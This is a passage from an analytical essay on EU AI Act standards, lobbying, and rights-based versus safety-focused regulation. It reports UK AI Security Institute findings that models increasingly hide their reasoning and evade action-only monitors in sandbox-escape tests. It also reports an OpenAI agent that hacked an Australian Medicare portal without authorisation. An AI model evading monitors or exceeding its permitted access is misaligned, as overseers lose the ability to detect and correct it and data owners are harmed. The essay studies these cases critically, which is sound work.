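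In one dispute, the committee did resist pressure from large companies. US technology firms pushed it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, and an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee warned that companies could have used this definition to balance profit against human rights. After more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission confirmed that the international standard does not fit the Act.

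In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry has the majority, but called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that civil society has more experts here than in the standards work for other safety laws. That is probably true but not very reassuring, because harmonised standards have never had to cover fundamental rights before. Engineers can measure whether a fraud score flags foreign parents more often, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference the law should tolerate. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes the dilemma that a standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions alone, while people with opposed interests may never reach consensus.

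More seats for civil society would not solve this. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw propose that the Commission take charge of politically contested standards by issuing "common specifications" (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Commission would still need advice from company engineers, but a public authority would be accountable for the standards.

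### The code of practice

Standards for general-purpose AI models are at an even earlier stage, so the Act relies on the code of practice in the meantime. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Ramsha Jahangir that he expected the code to set the regulatory benchmark.

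The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They began work in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that these participants did not have equal access. Model providers met the chairs of the drafting groups in dedicated workshops. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. Civil society groups, academics and smaller firms attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. They could react with emojis, but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat.

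Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out, denouncing the "exorbitant weight" of industry (De La Feld, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, 2025). Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Model developers were outnumbered, but Google's staff could talk to the drafters.

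One change between drafts comes close to showing that lobbying influenced a specific clause. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the first group to the second, and the drafters moved it in the third draft (March 2025). Civil society organisations protested in a joint letter (CDT, 2025), and a group of MEPs including Brando Benifei, one of the two who had led on the Act, told the Commission that the drafts were weakening the law (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025).

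According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a model's developer does not know everything that people will use it for, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. Industry had long made the same argument. It may have persuaded the drafters, or they may simply have agreed with it.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, is a compromise. Fundamental rights are still missing from its fixed list of systemic risks, but providers must also look for other potentially systemic risks that their model could pose. Providers draw up this second list themselves, so much depends on how critically the Commission's AI Office reads it. Benifei said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that providers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI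 code of practice*). By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Unlike critics who thought the drafts too weak, Ebers argued that the third draft went beyond the Act, for example by requiring outside evaluators to assess the riskiest models before release. He also objected that the drafting process lacked proper procedural rules, whereas an EU regulation governs how standards are made. Civil society groups had reason to agree with him on procedure, since clear rules could have given them the same access to the drafters as providers had.

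In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón (2026) go further and call the companies "co-governors". They closely read and coded the AI Act, the code and the 2019 ethics guidelines by a Commission expert group to compare who is responsible under each text and which risks it covers. Under the code, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and monitor and report on their own models, while the AI Office supervises. The 2019 guidelines give citizens and civil society a larger role and put more emphasis on the environment.

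This method can show what role a text gives companies, but not how the text came to be written or how companies use that role. The comparison also raises a difficulty, because SOMO counts 37 of the 56 experts in the 2019 group as representing the tech industry, yet Oleart and Flores Moleón find that group's guidelines the most open of the three texts. An industry majority evidently does not guarantee an industry-friendly document, at least when the document is not binding and companies have little to lose.

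### The request for a pause

Companies can fairly argue that regulators need their engineers, who know how the systems work and which tests are feasible, and that a law fixing every technical detail would be even more complex. Giorgi accepts the point about complexity but would not leave decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, and the delay is hardest on small firms. Unlike a large company, a start-up may not be able to afford lawyers to guess what a vague duty means, or to redo the work if they guess wrong. Even Corporate Europe Observatory expected delays to create more uncertainty for smaller firms.

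In early July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, 2025). The pause would have covered both the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and the high-risk duties, due a year later. The companies wanted time for "reasonable implementation", which late standards do make harder, but also for "further simplification of the new rules", so the pause would have been an opportunity to reopen the law.

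EDRi and its co-signatories replied in the open letter of 9 July that they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They warned that even "targeted changes" could grow, as had happened with the EU's first omnibus, on corporate sustainability. They also pointed out that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, which is meant to give civil society a formal role in applying the Act. They held industry mainly responsible for the late standards.

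The year lost over ISO/IEC 42001 supports that accusation for one of the ten subjects, and some people involved suspected companies of stalling on purpose. But the committee also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, an unfamiliar task that would have taken time anyway. Start-ups with no seat on JTC 21 had no part in the delay.

The companies got some of what they asked for. The AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, but those for general-purpose models had already started on time.

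Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay missed the real problem. In her view the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus made changes that are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the duties will be just as excessive in December 2027. Her criticism also counts against the strongest version of the claim about self-regulation, because companies writing their own rules would probably not have imposed such heavy duties on themselves. But legislators wrote the duties she objects to, and the standards will largely determine how heavy they are in practice. Whether they are excessive also depends on the harm they prevent. Checks on data and bias seem a modest demand for a system like the Dutch risk model, but may be harder to justify for a small firm whose product merely falls into a listed category.

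### The data omnibus and the November 2026 letter

The argument has since moved to the data omnibus, which the Commission proposed together with the AI Omnibus in November 2025. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops to prepare the package, and LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. LobbyControl also finds that the package closely matches the demands of large technology firms. The Commission may have been following Draghi's 2024 report, which had already singled out data protection and the AI Act for deregulation. According to SOMO, Draghi had heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation.

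According to Henrik Alexandersson's *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (2026), EDRi objects that the proposal could narrow what counts as personal data, make it easier for companies to develop AI with personal data by citing their "legitimate interest", and let them keep sensitive data in AI datasets. The Council adopted its position in October 2026. EDRi welcomed some of its corrections but criticised the Council for removing binding privacy signals, which would have let people set their preferences once in a browser instead of on every website. MEPs have tabled 1,840 amendments, some to strengthen people's rights and others to weaken them further.

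On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, EDRi and a broad coalition wrote to EU lawmakers, urging them not to sacrifice people's rights in the name of simplification. *Fundamentele rechten boven big tech* (2026), by Freedom Internet, a Dutch internet provider that co-signed the letter, summarizes its position that lawmakers may adapt rules to practice as long as fundamental rights do not suffer, and that rights and innovation are not opposites. The company also complains that the EU consults large international firms when drawing up such proposals, while often leaving out small and medium-sized European ones. The Commission should not assume that all small firms want the same simplification as Meta, although one provider with privacy-minded customers can't speak for all of them.

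## Rights-based and safety-focused arguments for regulation

Some technology companies that lobby for lighter rules also warn that their own products are dangerous. In September 2026, Penfrat mocked such warnings in two posts on Mastodon, a social network, under his own name rather than EDRi's.

### Penfrat's two satirical posts

In a post on 12 September, Penfrat (2026) imitated AI companies announcing that the Houthis in Yemen had used their models to build missile guidance software, and that Russia had used them to write code for attack drones. The companies then insist that their models "must be built into everything and used by everyone, right now". Penfrat implies that a company that believed its own warnings would not push its product on everybody, so either the warnings are insincere or the selling is reckless. Chen (2026) reported on a plan by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company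 Anthropic, in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* on the same day, but Penfrat did not name Amodei or any company.

Three days later, Penfrat (2026) wrote a satire in the voice of a steam locomotive company. The company says its "frontier model" has gone from barely working to over 100 km/h in an incredibly short time. One train went so fast that passengers threw up, and the company treats this as a moment to reflect on the risks of uncontained locomotives. With more coal and bigger boilers, it expects its models to fly into space and gain consciousness. Penfrat is mocking the leap from fast progress at one thing to completely different abilities, and companies that present a defect as proof of frightening power. The parody closely resembles real claims about AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that four years earlier models could hardly produce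 a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI firms.

Penfrat does not propose any rules in either post, and he does not claim that AI is harmless. He tagged the first post "noAI", which suggests hostility to the technology. A reader could conclude from the posts that governments should restrict what these companies sell, or that everyone should ignore the warnings.

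The inconsistency Penfrat mocks is real. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a good reason to examine Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't show that the warning is false, because a product can be useful to most customers and still be dangerous when a few people misuse it. Companies also list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincere fear or marketing.

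Amodei answers the charge by arguing that, since many companies and countries can build powerful AI, a careful company near the front can raise the others' safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His argument is coherent, but it is an argument for his own company's commercial success, so outsiders need better evidence than his word.

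The same caution applies to reassurance from Europe's tech industry, which has products to sell too. According to Clark and Haeck (2026), in *Don’t believe the doomers*, leading figures in the industry also dismiss the fear of extinction as hype and see the underlying problem as ultimately one of cybersecurity.

The locomotive parody is weaker because locomotives improved on one measure, speed, while AI has improved on several. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. He is not a neutral source, but outsiders can check these gains more easily than they can check a company's motives. Penfrat's parody still works against predictions that AI will become conscious, which these gains do not support. But people could lose control of AI that isn't conscious if it does things that nobody authorised and that people fail to catch.

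### The safety-focused view

The best case for putting severe risks first is that some harm from very capable models could be irreversible, so regulators can't wait for a scandal before correcting the law. Developers also cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave, so people have to rely on catching bad behaviour in time. Both points hold whether or not companies are sincere.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Developers commonly use a second AI model to watch an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down while planning, or both, and can block an action before it does damage. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how such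 oversight could weaken. By December the institute had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this measures ability, not inclination. Regulators still have to care about ability, since a model that can evade its monitor could misbehave without anyone finding out.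 AISI is also a more credible source on this than Anthropic, because it doesn't sell a model.

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, turns the concern into proposals for binding law. He opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would require:

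1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model (one of the most capable) or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
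4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. For example, a much stronger new model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that, for the fifth principle, Amodei now prefers blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than capping computing power. Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

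Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company gives something up by taking these steps, which counts against reading its warnings as pure advertising. But a company near the front can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a newcomer can, so the proposed law might also protect Anthropic's position. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

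### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Nine days after Penfrat's joke about sick passengers, the Australian government disclosed a more serious incident. An OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI researchers had given it the task of researching public spending on medicine. Nobody had asked it to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

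- **19 June:** The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, tries and fails to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public files.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the breach after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
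- **11 September:** Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The portal held non-sensitive information, and by late September investigators had no evidence that the agent had reached personal data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable", criticised the delay, and ordered advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

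The agent pursued a harmless goal by unauthorised means, and a leading AI company overlooked this for weeks. That supports the worry about oversight among people who put safety first, though it falls far short of a complete loss of control over AI. The breach matters for digital rights because a public body depended on a foreign company to tell it what had happened on its own server. If the portal had held patient records, the patients would also have had to wait to find out about the breach.

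A duty to disclose incidents, like the one Amodei proposes, could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have helped in the weeks before, when OpenAI did not know of the incident. To catch the agent in June, OpenAI would have needed effective live monitoring, which AISI finds is becoming harder. No duty on OpenAI would have fixed the last delay, which was inside the Australian government.

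### Four points of difference

EDRi and its partners prioritize people whom authorities and companies already score, watch or refuse, such as the Dutch parents. Amodei prioritizes harm that could reach anyone but may never happen. Neither priority is obviously right. The harm to the Dutch parents is certain, but no court could compensate people killed in a biological attack. Yet claims about a small chance of an enormous disaster are easy to make and hard to check. If regulators always dealt with the largest imaginable harm first, they would never address the harm to benefit claimants.

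The two approaches also cover different systems. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what people use a system for, while Amodei's depend on how capable it is. The Dutch risk model, which only sorted benefit claims, and Hungary's face-matching software would both fall below any threshold for frontier models. Conversely, an internal agent that looks up medical spending is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Act covers powerful models separately, through its duties for general-purpose AI.

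Both sides want checks before harm occurs, but they disagree about when. The AI Act requires a welfare agency to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before first using it. Amodei wants the first assessment when training begins because, as Parekh explains, a model can go wrong or be stolen before its release. The Medicare breach supports his view, since the agent was internal. But nobody can tell during training which agency will later use a model or whom it will wrongly flag.

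The two kinds of argument differ most over remedies. The AI Act gives individuals a limited right to complain and sometimes a limited right to an explanation. Amodei's five principles give powers to agencies and evaluators but none to the person harmed. According to Parekh, he says that complying with regulation should not shield AI companies from liability, so an injured person could still sue. That is little use to a parent whose benefit has stopped, because her dispute is with a public authority, not an AI company.

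### Voluntary promises and binding law

Amodei sounds much like EDRi on self-regulation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger the public. Both want binding duties and outside scrutiny, but they may not want the same things scrutinised, since Amodei's list of risks to test for does not mention discrimination.

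The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows why advocates of regulation distrust voluntary promises. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The design is sensible, and the outside auditor makes it more than a company's promise to check itself. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

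According to Basu, Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually follow, but it gives no authority the power to punish a company that breaks its commitments.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. The EU already has binding law, so the question there is which parts get enforced.

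### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, an analysis for the Belgian magazine Apache, Walraven (2026) argues that focusing on hypothetical risks makes people lose sight of actual harm. In Walraven's account, an insider predicts the apocalypse, chief executives plead for a slowdown, and the AI bosses end up at the White House making vague agreements on self-regulation. Penfrat's posts bring Walraven's wider argument to mind, but he does not make it in either of them.

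The White House accord fits this account well, because the companies got an agreement with no legal force after a run of safety failures. But Amodei, one of the most prominent people giving the warnings, is asking for a law that would let the government stop his company from training a model. Walraven's claim that AI scientists reject the fear of a superintelligence that escapes control and wipes out humanity is too sweeping. Taylor and colleagues do not predict extinction, but they write that "Alignment is not solved" and that oversight is increasingly critical.

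The claim about distraction also holds only if attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. There is some support for this in the code of practice, whose drafters dropped large-scale discrimination from the mandatory risks, though they gave a different reason. But alarm about AI could also create an opening for privacy campaigners. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that the new Congress would probably concentrate on national security risks, but that there might also be hope for national data privacy laws, which have failed before.

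The obvious reply to Walraven is that one law can address both kinds of harm, as the AI Act already does on paper. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, warned in September 2026 that the debate over AI's risks was becoming divisive. The text of the Act gives the two sides less to disagree about than their rhetoric suggests.

Rights-based and safety-focused priorities are more likely to compete for resources in enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but both need public money and staff who can examine an AI system without relying on the company that built it. The AI Omnibus has already delayed the high-risk duties that would protect benefit claimants, though legislators did not give fear of extinction as a reason. A government that hires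 specialists only to test frontier models will not have enough people to check fraud scores when those duties begin.
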